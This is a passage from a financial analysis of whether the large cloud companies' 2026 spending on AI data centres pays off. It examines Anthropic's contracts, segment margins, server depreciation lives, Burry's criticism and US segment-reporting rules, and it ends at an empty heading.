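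Segment operating profit excludes such gains, but net income and earnings per share, the figures usually quoted in headlines, include them. Comparing Amazon's net income with its spending on AI data centres would therefore count a rise in Anthropic's share price as a return on the data centres.

Anthropic's own accounts show large charges where its investors' accounts show gains. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge for the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which it had promised to turn into shares. capefearadvisors describes the investor's gain as the mirror of the issuer's charge. That is right for the notes but only loosely describes Amazon's $12.3 billion gain, which came mostly from preferred shares, while Anthropic's charge came from notes.

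Until November, holders of Anthropic's preferred shares could revalue them only when an event such as a new funding round gave evidence of the price. Anthropic closed its public offering on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Under US accounting rules, a company that holds listed shares must generally include changes in their price in its quarterly profit. The suppliers mostly hold a non-voting class, but it generally converts into the listed class when sold to an unrelated buyer, so they will probably have to value their shares at the market price.

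That could change Amazon's profit a great deal. By Parekh's account, Anthropic would have been worth up to $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, so at $83 it was worth about $1.5 trillion. If Amazon held the full 12% that its ownership limit allows, its shares would be worth about $180 billion. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would then cut Amazon's pre-tax profit by $18 billion, slightly more than AWS's operating profit for the third quarter. Amazon's actual holding is probably somewhat smaller, partly because the offering created new shares.

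A fall in Anthropic's shares might also be a sign that its growth was slowing. Amazon would then face a loss on its investment just as investors began to doubt its largest contracts. Most suppliers do not face this combined risk, because they do not own part of their biggest customers.

### Binding contracts and other customers

In the cloud companies' defense, these commitments are contracts, whatever the state of the AI market. Anthropic must pay its minimums "regardless of actual usage" and, with some exceptions, make up any shortfall in its spending with Google or Amazon. It can leave any of the three agreements only if that supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, although it may cancel capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. Sean calls this some of the most bankable revenue the clouds have for building AI capacity, but it becomes revenue only as they deliver the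 capacity.

Zinner notes that a right to be paid does not guarantee that the customer will have the money. Anthropic clearly will for the next year or so. At the end of September, before its public offering, it held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $70.7 billion due over the following twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had about $131 billion. Zitron's complaint that the labs pay their bills with investors' money is therefore hard to support for Anthropic at present, though its computing cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025.

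The years after that are less secure. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion for a little over three years, or $117 billion a year. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Anthropic could pay these bills out of revenue only if it kept growing quickly, as it acknowledges in its prospectus.

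Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Anthropic's own backlog was about $10.8 billion in June, roughly one-eightieth of what it has committed to pay. Its ability to pay Amazon under a long contract therefore depends on many customers with short ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans its capacity around a fairly pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

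However, those users are numerous. At the end of September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 who had each brought in over $10 million. In the insurer example, the cloud company depends on the lab, which in turn depends on the insurer. If the lab failed, the insurer would probably still want an AI model and might well run a rival's on the same machines. Counting the labs as two customers therefore makes demand for the computing that serves users look more concentrated than it is. This reasoning does not apply to the computing used for training new models, because no outside customer has ordered it. Training was the larger part of Anthropic's spending in the first half.

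Anthropic is also trying to rely less on the cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a programme named Anthropic Direct. Partners will provide buildings and power, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its investment in computing. The minimums protect the business the cloud companies have already signed, but their business with Anthropic may not grow as fast after that.

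Hood stressed in July that Microsoft's business with customers other than the labs is growing too. Its commercial bookings, meaning new contracts signed in the quarter, rose 18% excluding OpenAI and 10% including it. All of the backlog's growth since the previous quarter came from customers other than the frontier model companies.

Excluding OpenAI, Azure's revenue grew by roughly 25% in the year to June 2026, against the 41% that Microsoft reported for Azure as a whole. This calculation subtracts OpenAI's $24.1 billion from that year and an estimated $10.2 billion from the year before, leaving $77.8 billion and about $62 billion. For the September quarter, the same calculation gives about 27%, against 48%. If a fifth of OpenAI's payments are recorded outside Azure, growth excluding OpenAI rises to about 29% for the year. Azure would still be growing fast by most standards without OpenAI,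 but its growth would not have accelerated nearly as much.

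## Whether AI revenue covers the cost

Cloud sales are growing quickly, whether or not sales to the two labs are counted, but they justify the spending only if they bring in more than it costs to buy, house and run the machines. The nearest published evidence is each cloud segment's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue). These margins are high but are a poor guide to the profit on AI.

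### The margins of the cloud segments

| Segment | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 32.9% | 39.4% | 38.6% |
| Google Cloud | 20.7% | 35.6% | 36.2% |
| Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud | About 41% | 41% | Not published |

*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) gives AWS's second-quarter margins, and Axios gives the other two companies'. AWS's third-quarter margin was about 38.6%, based on the $17.77 billion of operating profit and $45.98 billion of sales in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Yicai gives Google Cloud's third-quarter margin.

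Microsoft has no third-quarter figure because it abolished the segment. It no longer reports costs and operating margins for its three former segments, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. The new Agents and Infra segment had an operating profit of $40.56 billion (杨, 2026, *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*), a margin of about 53%. This does not show that AI became more profitable over the summer, because the segment also includes Microsoft's traditional business software, which has very high margins (The Star, 2026, *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift*).

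AWS's results also combine AI with older business, so they are consistent with almost any AI margin. The projection from Amazon's July run rate put AWS's AI sales at about $8 billion in the third quarter, which leaves $38 billion for everything else. Calculating the margin on the $8 billion would require knowing how much the older business earned.

| Assumed margin on AWS's older business | Profit left for AI | Margin on AI |
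|---|---|---|
| 35% | $4.5 billion | 56% |
| 40% | $2.6 billion | 32% |
| 45% | $0.7 billion | 8% |

If AWS's older business had a margin of 47%, AI would have made a small loss. AWS as a whole had a margin of about 37% in 2024, when AI was a small part of it. If the older business still earned that, AI's margin would now be higher, at 46%. Rishi Jaluria of RBC believes AI is less profitable than the older business. He could be right, because AWS may be earning more from its older services now that computing power is scarce.

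AWS's recent growth looks less profitable than the average. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its operating profit rose by 49 cents for each extra dollar of sales. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, it rose by only about 31 cents. One quarter is weak evidence, since costs such as staff shares and repairs vary from quarter to quarter, but an outsider would expect a fall like this if AI made up a growing share of sales and earned less.

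Microsoft's steady 41% operating margin also hides a rise in the cost of the machines as a share of revenue. Microsoft told analysts in July that Intelligent Cloud's revenue had grown by 32% over the year and its gross margin, in dollars, by 24%. At those rates, a segment that kept 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its services a year earlier would now keep about 56. The operating margin held up because operating expenses, such as research and sales staff, grew by only 10%. Profits may still surge if AI investment slows, as Axios suggested, but Microsoft can't hold down its other costs indefinitely.

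On the same call, Microsoft gave rare direct evidence about an AI product, saying that growing use of GitHub Copilot had lowered Intelligent Cloud's gross margin. The margin then improved during the quarter after Microsoft began charging by usage in June. Under a flat subscription, a programmer who uses Copilot more costs Microsoft more but pays the same. Rising use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which most customers still buy by the seat, also slightly lowered the Office segment's gross margin.

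For Meta, only the company-wide margin is available. It fell from 40% to 20% in the third quarter, Yicai reports, but $9.89 billion of legal costs caused most of the fall. Without those costs, the margin was about 35%, and operating profit grew by 11.4% while revenue grew by 26%. Meta's other costs, which include AI computing and AI researchers, therefore grew faster than its revenue.

### Costs that have not reached the profit figures

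A company starts to depreciate a machine or building when it is ready for use. Until then, a half-built data centre or a rack of GPUs waiting for a power connection is recorded on the balance sheet and does not reduce reported profit. Today's margins therefore reflect sales from the machines now running, but not the cost of those not yet in use.

AWS's property and equipment grew from $190 billion to $223 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Gerut. If 65% of the extra $33 billion was servers that last six years and 35% was buildings that last 30, it would add about $1 billion of depreciation a quarter once all of it was in service. That is 2.3% of AWS's second-quarter sales. One quarter's construction could therefore lower AWS's margin by more than two percentage points if it brought in no new revenue, though it will bring in some.

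Alphabet's executives warned that the cost of adding capacity would put pressure on Google Cloud's margin in the coming quarters, but the margin rose slightly in the third quarter.

### What useful life does to profit

Once a server is running, its yearly depreciation charge depends on how long the company expects to keep it. If all of Alphabet's third-quarter spending of $51.4 billion went on technical infrastructure, $33.4 billion of it was for servers and networking equipment. Alphabet told analysts that this equipment generally has a useful life of six years, as Fitzgerald quotes, and that its data centres last between seven and 40 years.

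| Expected life of the servers | Yearly charge, years 1 to 3 | Yearly charge, years 4 to 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $33.4 billion |
| Three years | $11.1 billion | None | $33.4 billion |

The choice of useful life affects when the cost reduces Alphabet's profits, not how much Alphabet paid. If a company bought the same amount every year, lower charges on old servers would soon offset higher charges on new ones. They don't when purchases double every year, because the newest batch is always the largest. Depreciation on a full year of purchases at the third quarter's pace would be $22 billion a year higher for Alphabet with three-year lives than with six-year lives. That is about half of Google Cloud's operating profit, which is $44 billion a year at the third quarter's rate.

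If a company overestimates how long its servers will last, it has to record larger expenses later. Suppose Alphabet spreads the $33.4 billion over six years but decides after two that the servers will last only one more. It would have to charge the remaining $22.3 billion in the third year, instead of the $5.6 billion it had planned.

The four companies' published lives have moved mostly in one direction.

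| Company | Expected life of servers | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five or six years | Raised from five to six in January 2024, then cut back to five for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Raised from four to six in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six in July 2022 |
| Meta | Five and a half years | Raised from five in January 2025 |

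Microsoft's change in accounting estimate added about $3.7 billion to its operating profit in the first year, and Alphabet's cut depreciation by about $3.9 billion. Microsoft cited the change, along with Azure's growth, as a reason Intelligent Cloud's gross margin rose by $8.9 billion in the year to June 2023, so part of the segment's increase did not come from better business.

In January 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate of how long some of its equipment would last, while Meta lengthened its own, although both were buying large numbers of AI chips. Amazon had also retired some servers and networking equipment early at the end of 2024, at a cost of about $920 million. Meta expected its change to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The two companies use their machines differently, so both estimates could be right, but the accounting rules leave a good deal of room for judgement.

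### Michael Burry's objection

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, attacked these estimates in November 2025. He wrote on X that overstating the useful lives of assets to boost profits was "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He argued that buying far more Nvidia chips should not lead companies to expect their equipment to last longer, because Nvidia releases new products every two or three years. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Meta would overstate its profits by about 21% and Oracle by about 27%.

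The argument depends on electricity as much as on the chips. An old GPU may still work, but a newer one would make better use of the same space and power. If a company can't get more power, it may be better off scrapping a working chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave Burry some support in March 2025, when he joked that once the new generation was shipping in volume, nobody would take the old one for free.

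Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they stay useful. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that same month that A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, were still fully used. Michael Intrator, chief executive of the AI cloud firm CoreWeave, said that when the contract for a batch of H100 chips from 2022 ended, another customer booked them at 95% of the original price. Google's infrastructure chief said that even the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used.

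Burry answered, correctly, that a chip can be in use without making money. Suppose Larkfield pays $40,000 for a GPU, including its share of the server, and rents it out for 80% of the year, or about 7,000 hours. Electricity costs about $1,100 a year. At $1 an hour the GPU brings in $7,000 a year, so Larkfield is better off running it than switching it off. But over six years the GPU also costs $6,700 a year in depreciation, so Larkfield loses about $800 a year. To break even, it needs an average rent of $1.11 an hour if the GPU lasts six years, or $2.06 if it lasts only three, before paying for the building or any staff.

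The argument therefore depends on what customers will pay to rent a chip in its fourth, fifth and sixth years. Intrator's example is the best evidence because it includes a price, but it concerns a chip about three years old during a severe shortage. Hardly any chips from the present boom have reached their fifth year, and the A100s that Nvidia cited date from a time when companies bought far fewer chips. Full utilisation is also to be expected while demand exceeds supply. If supply caught up, the oldest chips would probably be the first to stand idle.

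Microsoft said in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. Software improvements like that lengthen an old chip's useful life by letting it do more work, but they also reduce the number of chips needed for a given amount of work.

The fraud claim is the weakest part of Burry's charge, because the companies publish their useful lives, explain changes and state the effect on profit, and auditors review the estimates. But if servers last only three years, as he assumes, his total may now be too low. The four companies expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If 60% of that went on servers, using three-year lives instead of six would add about $73 billion a year to depreciation from the 2026 purchases alone, or $146 billion over 2027 and 2028. The true error is probably smaller even if he is right about AI chips, because many of those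 servers are ordinary ones that face less competition from new models. Amazon's five-year life for part of its equipment seems more cautious for AI machines than six years, but nobody will have good evidence before about 2028.

### How much revenue the spending needs

Another method is to start from the cost and calculate how much revenue would cover it. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, published the best-known version in *AI's $200B Question* (2023) and updated it in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He began with Nvidia's expected annual sales of data-centre chips. He doubled that figure because the chips are about half the cost of owning and running a data centre, then doubled the result so that whoever sells the AI product to end users could earn a gross margin of 50%.

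| Version | Nvidia's sales, annualised | Whole data centre | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Cahn, June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| The same sum with Nvidia's latest quarter | $431 billion | $862 billion | $1.7 trillion |

Cahn found a gap of $125 billion in 2023 and $500 billion in 2024, even using generous guesses at the industry's AI revenue. The last row uses Nvidia's data-centre revenue of about $108 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

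The $1.7 trillion is easy to misread. It is the revenue that one year's chips must earn over their whole lives, as Cahn explained in 2023, so setting it against a single year of sales makes the gap look too large. The chips in service today come from several years of purchases, each smaller than the next. If Nvidia's data-centre sales have doubled every year, the revenue needed in a single year works out as follows:

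1. Nvidia's sales over the last four quarters were about $339 billion.
2. The five years before that add $169 billion, $85 billion, $42 billion, $21 billion and $11 billion, for a total of about $666 billion.
3. Spread over six years, the chips cost $111 billion a year.
4. Multiplying by four, as Cahn does, gives required revenue of about $444 billion a year.

If the chips last three years instead of six, only the three newest batches count, but each costs twice as much a year, and buyers need about $790 billion in annual revenue. Nvidia's sales grew faster in 2023 than this estimate assumes, so the older batches were probably smaller than calculated here. The revenue buyers need will also keep rising. If Nvidia's sales stayed at their present level for six years, buyers would need the full $1.7 trillion every year.

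#### Testing the two doublings

Alphabet's spending is a check on the first doubling. Its total of $51.4 billion was 1.54 times what the servers and networking equipment cost. Huang gave similar proportions in August 2025, when he said that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion and that about $35 billion of it went to Nvidia, a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Electricity for a gigawatt running all year at seven cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $0.6 billion, or $3.7 billion over six years, which raises the factor by only about 0.1. A factor of 1.7 seems fair, and a factor of two leaves room for staff, repairs and interest.

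Anthropic's accounts are a good test of Cahn's second doubling. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times its computing cost, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million. With its other costs unchanged, it would have needed a ratio of nearly 1.8 to break even. The computing cost includes training new models, which a lab could cut back for a while but not for long if it wants to stay competitive. For a frontier lab, then, Cahn's assumption that revenue must be twice the computing cost is about right.

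But Cahn left out the cloud company's own profit, as he acknowledged. If a lab rents its chips from a cloud company that wants a 35% margin, the rent is 1.54 times the cloud company's cost, and the lab has to earn 1.8 times the rent. Multiplying these by the 1.7 for the data centre means the chips must bring in about 4.7 times their price. If the cloud company sells an AI service straight to a business, only its own margin counts, so the factor is 2.6. Multiplying the $111 billion by these two factors gives a range of about $290 billion to $520 billion a year.

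Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest sellers of AI to final users, had combined annualised revenue of about $110 billion this autumn. Copilot, Google's AI products and many smaller services would add to that, though probably not enough to reach even the bottom of the range. The comparison is a little unfair because many Nvidia chips are never used for an AI product that anyone buys. Meta, which takes perhaps an eighth of Nvidia's data-centre sales, uses its chips largely to choose posts and advertisements, and governments and universities don't need to earn a margin. However, the sum omits Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and including them would raise the revenue needed.

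#### Setting a target return

A fixed margin doesn't account for how long it takes to earn the money back. A dollar earned back in six years is worth much less than a dollar earned back in one, because the money could have earned interest elsewhere. JPMorgan analysts allowed for this in November 2025 when they calculated that a 10% return on the AI investment they expected by 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely. They equated that to about $35 a month from every iPhone user.

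JPMorgan's figure may be too low. It put the total investment at more than $5 trillion, and a 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year. That would leave only $150 billion of the $650 billion in annual revenue for electricity, staff and replacing chips that wear out or fall behind. The figure is more plausible if the chips last a long time, which Burry disputes.

The method is more informative for a single company. In the third quarter, Alphabet spent $33.4 billion on servers and $18.0 billion on data centres that last 20 years. The yearly amount needed to repay this spending with a given return is calculated in the same way as a mortgage payment. The table shows the yearly revenue needed to cover that amount if electricity, staff and other running costs take a quarter of revenue.

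| Life of the servers | 5% return | 10% return | 20% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $10.7 billion | $13.0 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Three years | $18.3 billion | $20.7 billion | $26.1 billion |

Halving the life of the servers raises the required revenue more than doubling the target return from 10% to 20% does, so server life is the more important of these assumptions for an investor to study.

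Alphabet spent $131.95 billion in the first nine months of 2026, by Fitzgerald's figures. If that spending is split in the same proportions and the servers last six years, Alphabet would need about $33 billion of extra revenue a year to earn a 10% return. Google Cloud's annualised revenue grew by about $62 billion over the year to September. Not all of that growth came from AI, some came from one-off sales of TPU systems, and most must have come from machines that Alphabet bought earlier. Part of the spending serves Search and YouTube, which earn their return through advertising. Even so, a 10% return seems achievable if Google Cloud's growth continues.

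That is a much more favorable result than the industry-wide sum gives, and the labs account for a good part of the difference. When Anthropic or OpenAI rents computing power, the cloud company earns revenue and can make a profit whether or not the lab does. The labs have been covering their shortfall with money from investors. The cloud companies' AI business can therefore cover its costs for some years while the industry as a whole doesn't, and the gap that Cahn described would affect them only when the labs stopped raising money or cut their orders.

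### Free cash flow

Investors who distrust depreciation often look at free cash flow because it doesn't depend on estimates of how long assets will remain useful. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow was negative at three of the four companies. The amounts are in billions of dollars and come from Yicai's comparison and the companies' own figures. Cash from operations at Amazon and Alphabet was calculated by adding spending back to free cash flow.

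| Company | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 |

Together the four companies spent $26.1 billion more than their operations brought in. Over the twelve months to September, their operations still brought in $62.4 billion more than the companies spent, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald.

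The ranking partly reflects incidental factors. Without its $5.2 billion European fine, Alphabet would have had free cash flow of about minus $3.9 billion, and it also spent cash on parts for TPU systems. Microsoft acquired $7.4 billion of assets through finance leases, and if it had paid cash for them, its free cash flow would have been $11.2 billion. Late deliveries lowered Microsoft's capital expenditure but probably did little to raise its free cash flow, because it seems to have planned to take much of that capacity on finance leases.

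None of these figures measures whether the investment is profitable. Suppose each dollar Larkfield spends on data centres returns 30 cents a year for six years, starting the year after it is spent, for a total of $1.80. Each dollar a rival spends returns 15 cents a year over the same period, or 90 cents in total, so the rival loses money. Larkfield sees the opportunity and doubles its spending each year, while the rival stops investing in the third year.

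| Billions of dollars | Larkfield | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in years 1, 2 and 3 | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 10, 2 |
| Cash received in year 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Free cash flow in year 3 | −31 | 1 |

The company with the excellent projects has a large deficit, and the company that is losing money on every project has a surplus.

Jassy made the same point about timing in his April letter. In October, Amazon's management told analysts that the spending would increase free cash flow and earn an excellent return on capital in the long run, 鲍 reports. Jassy said that spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity would not last that long, and that "we can fund this plan".

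Free cash flow is much better evidence about funding. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings, borrow or sell shares, and if it borrows, it depends on lenders as well as customers. According to Yicai, S&P Global Ratings expects negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 at the six large companies it covers (these four, Oracle and SpaceX), with a recovery only around 2029. Companies as profitable as these four can fund such deficits for a few years without much difficulty.

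Free cash flow will be a better measure of returns once spending levels off, because the cash from earlier data centres can then be compared with a steady cost of replacing them. An AI practitioner quoted by Yicai described a similar test, in which revenue growth has to cover depreciation, running costs, interest and the next round of hardware. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, so free cash flow can't provide that test until at least 2028.

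## Which reporting rules apply and what they leave to the company

A US company has to report AI as a separate business only if its top management runs it as one. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the accounting rules. The SEC enforces them and adds its own requirements.

### Why AI is not a segment

Under what FASB calls the management approach, a company's segments are the parts whose results the "chief operating decision maker", usually the chief executive, regularly reviews to allocate money and judge performance. Deloitte's *5.11 Segments*, a guide for companies preparing to go public, lists a segment's other characteristics, such as being able to earn revenue and incur expenses. A company must report a segment separately if that segment makes up at least 10% of the segments' combined revenue, profit or assets.

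A company applies these tests only to parts of its business that count as operating segments. If the chief executive reviews results for the cloud business as a whole, the company does not test the AI business within it, however large it grows. If tested, AI would pass the revenue test at Microsoft, where estimated AI revenue of $13.8 billion for the September 2026 quarter is 15% of the total. It would fail the revenue test at Amazon, where AWS's AI sales of about $8 billion were 4% of the company's total, though it might pass the asset test.

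An executive who quotes an AI run rate has seen an AI revenue figure, but AI would normally count as a segment only if the chief executive also reviewed some measure of its profit.

Phelps and Boissou of the accounting firm KPMG write in *Segment reporting (post-ASU 2023-07)* (2024) that a company's internal structure determines how it presents segment information. A reorganisation can therefore change what outsiders see, as it did when Microsoft went from three segments to two. Microsoft has to restate earlier periods for the new segments, so investors can compare Agents and Infra with its past results, but they get no new results for Intelligent Cloud.

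The management approach also helps explain why Amazon publishes each segment's additions to property and equipment and Microsoft does not. A company has to report those additions only if its chief decision-maker regularly receives them or uses them to assess the segment's assets. If a company gives no asset figures for a segment, it must say so and explain why.

### How AWS and YouTube became visible

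Before 2015, Amazon reported AWS's sales in a row named "other", so outsiders had to guess their size. Many analysts thought the business made little or no money. In April 2015, Amazon published AWS's results as a segment for the first time, with quarterly sales of $1.57 billion and operating profit of $265 million. AWS brought in only 7% of Amazon's sales but earned more than the company as a whole, which reported $255 million after losses abroad and costs that Amazon did not charge to any segment. Amazon's shares rose about 14% the next day.

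The new figure still depended on how management measured profit. At first Amazon left the cost of paying staff in shares out of its segments' results. When it began including that cost in 2016, AWS's restated profit for the same quarter of 2015 fell from $265 million to $195 million, and its margin from 17% to 12%.

In 2017 and 2018, SEC staff asked Alphabet why it did not report YouTube separately. Alphabet answered that Larry Page, then its chief executive, did not review YouTube's results on their own. That answer is consistent with the rules, whose main weakness is that a company can avoid reporting a business separately by keeping its results out of the chief executive's regular reports. In February 2020, shortly after Sundar Pichai replaced Page, Alphabet published YouTube's advertising revenue, $15.1 billion for 2019, but not its profit.

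Microsoft or Amazon could report AI revenue in its own row without making AI a segment. That would settle much of the argument over run rates.

### The 2023 change to segment expenses

FASB issued *Segment Reporting (Topic 280)* (2023), also known as ASU 2023-07, in response to investors who wanted more detail about segments' costs. Companies first applied it to their annual reports for financial years starting after December 15, 2023, and to quarterly reports a year later. They now have to publish any significant expense that they regularly report to the chief decision-maker and that counts towards a segment's profit. They group the remaining costs as "other segment items" and describe what these contain.

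Suppose the chief executive of Larkfield, the invented company, gets this monthly report on the cloud segment, scaled up here to a quarter:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Sales | 12.0 |
| Staff | 2.5 |
| Depreciation | 2.8 |
| Electricity | 0.9 |
| Other costs | 1.6 |
| Operating profit | 4.2 |

Larkfield would have to publish the rows for staff, depreciation and electricity if they are significant. Investors could then see whether depreciation was taking a growing share of cloud sales, one of the first signs they would expect if AI were lowering the margin. They still could not tell how much of the $2.8 billion was for AI servers, because the report sorts costs by type.

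If the chief executive also received a row for the cost of running AI models, Larkfield would probably have to publish that too. The rule even covers expenses that are easy to calculate from the regular reports, such as an AI cost of $3 billion when the reports show AI sales of $4 billion and an AI margin of 25%. Outsiders don't know whether the four companies' executives receive anything like this.

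Managers also have some discretion over what is "significant". FASB did not explicitly define the word, as BDO's *FASB Updates Segment Reporting Disclosures* notes, but it explained that an omission is significant if it would change how investors allocate their money. BDO suggests that companies consider what they tell investors elsewhere when deciding what is significant. A company that discusses AI costs on every earnings call would find it awkward to treat them as insignificant in its accounts.

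The 2023 change did not alter how companies identify segments, so it did not make AI a separate segment. The rules do require a company to disclose significant changes in how it divides costs among segments, and any effect on their profit. Microsoft would therefore have to disclose a significant change to its formula for dividing AI infrastructure costs.

### The coming breakdown of expenses

FASB's next change, ASU 2024-03, applies to the whole company's income statement. For each main line of expense, such as cost of revenue or research and development, a company will have to show in a note how much came from employee compensation, depreciation, inventory purchases and a few other categories, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FASB sets new reporting standards for disclosure of expenses*.

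FASB's disaggregation standard applies to annual periods beginning after December 15, 2026, and to quarters within annual periods beginning after December 15, 2027, according to Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard*. Companies may adopt it earlier. The latest start dates for the four companies are as follows.

| Company | First annual report with the breakdown | First quarterly report |
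|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | For 2027, due in early 2028 | January to March 2028 |
| Microsoft | For the year to June 2028 | July to September 2028 |

The most useful new figure will be depreciation within research and development. Suppose Larkfield's depreciation for the quarter is $4.5 billion, of which it charges $3 billion to cost of revenue and $1.5 billion to research. The $3 billion comes mostly from machines that serve customers, and the $1.5 billion mostly from machines that researchers use, many of them to train models. Outsiders could then better estimate the cost of developing models, as opposed to running them. This would help most with Alphabet, because Google Cloud's profit leaves out part of the cost of model research.

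The note will help less at Amazon, because the company has combined research staff and the cost of running AWS's data centres in one line, technology and infrastructure. No company has to separate servers from buildings, or AI from other work, in the note, so it won't settle Michael Burry's argument about how long AI chips last. Rent on operating leases doesn't count as depreciation, so as Microsoft classes more of its data-centre leases as operating leases, depreciation will cover less of what it pays for computing.

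### Figures that companies choose themselves

Run rates, seat counts and growth in tokens fall under different rules. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results* (2020) covers the figures that a company chooses to publish in the commentary section of its 10-K and 10-Q. WilmerHale's *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020) explains that a company should first check whether an existing rule already governs the figure and, if so, follow that rule fully. Otherwise the company should define the figure, describe the calculation, and state why the figure is useful to investors and how management uses it. If the method changes in a way that matters, the company should explain the change, the reason for it and its effect.

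If this applied to the AI figures of 2026, Microsoft would have to define "our AI business" and say whether it had multiplied a month's or a quarter's revenue to get an annual figure. Amazon would have to explain how much of the growth in its chip run rate came from including Nitro.

But the AI totals came from earnings calls, a shareholder letter and press releases. The guidance does not address figures outside the commentary section, according to a note by the law firm Proskauer, which still advises companies to consider giving similar context elsewhere. The guidance also does not require a company to publish a figure or to keep publishing it. A strict reading would have required Microsoft to give more context for its $37 billion figure in April, but not to update it in July.

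### The proposal for half-yearly reports

The SEC is considering a change that could give outsiders less information. In May 2026, it proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of their three 10-Qs (SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026)). The commissioners would have to vote again before the change could take effect (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Semiannual Reporting Proposal Clears White House Review* (2026)). It was still a proposal on November 24, when a group of Wharton professors criticised it for overstating the benefits and understating the harms (Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026)).

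As of August 8, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters to the SEC were against its plan to let companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, according to a tracker by Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University (MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*). Letter writers are not a random sample of investors, but the opponents include the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members manage about $5.2 trillion (*Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting with Semiannual*, 2026). Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, attributed much of the opposition to "a misunderstanding about what the proposal is" (Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins*). He is right that half-yearly reporting would be optional for companies, but investors couldn't opt out of a company's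 choice.

The SEC estimated that a company would save nearly $198,000 a year by switching to semiannual reporting, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins*. Amazon spent that much on capital projects about every 20 seconds in the third quarter of 2026, so the savings alone would be a poor reason for any of the four companies to switch. Many companies that switch will probably keep releasing important financial information every quarter, at least at first, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026).

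That would preserve the revenue and capital expenditure figures, but companies would publish the notes to their accounts less often, including the new expense notes that FASB requires. Under half-yearly reporting, investors might have had to wait for the annual report in early 2027 to learn of Alphabet's $130.5 billion of leases that had not yet started, which Alphabet left out of its October press release. Estimators would also lose some of the quarterly accounts that Epoch AI uses to build its spending series.

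### Asking the companies for more

SEC staff can press a company through comment letters, as they did over YouTube, and EY (2024) noted that segment reporting was among their stated review priorities for 2024. The letters work well when a company has misapplied a rule, but they are less effective for AI, because a company whose chief executive reviews only the whole cloud business is following the rule when it doesn't report AI separately.

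Shareholders can also ask by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Their proposals on AI have tended to concern risks rather than revenue. In 2023, for example, the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft to report on the dangers of misinformation from generative AI. Microsoft's board opposed the proposal and shareholders voted it down. SEC rules let qualifying shareholders place a proposal in the documents that a company sends out before the meeting. This route may narrow, because the SEC moved in September 2026 to scrap those rules, as Beyoud (2026) reported in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*.

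### Whether the rules should require an AI line

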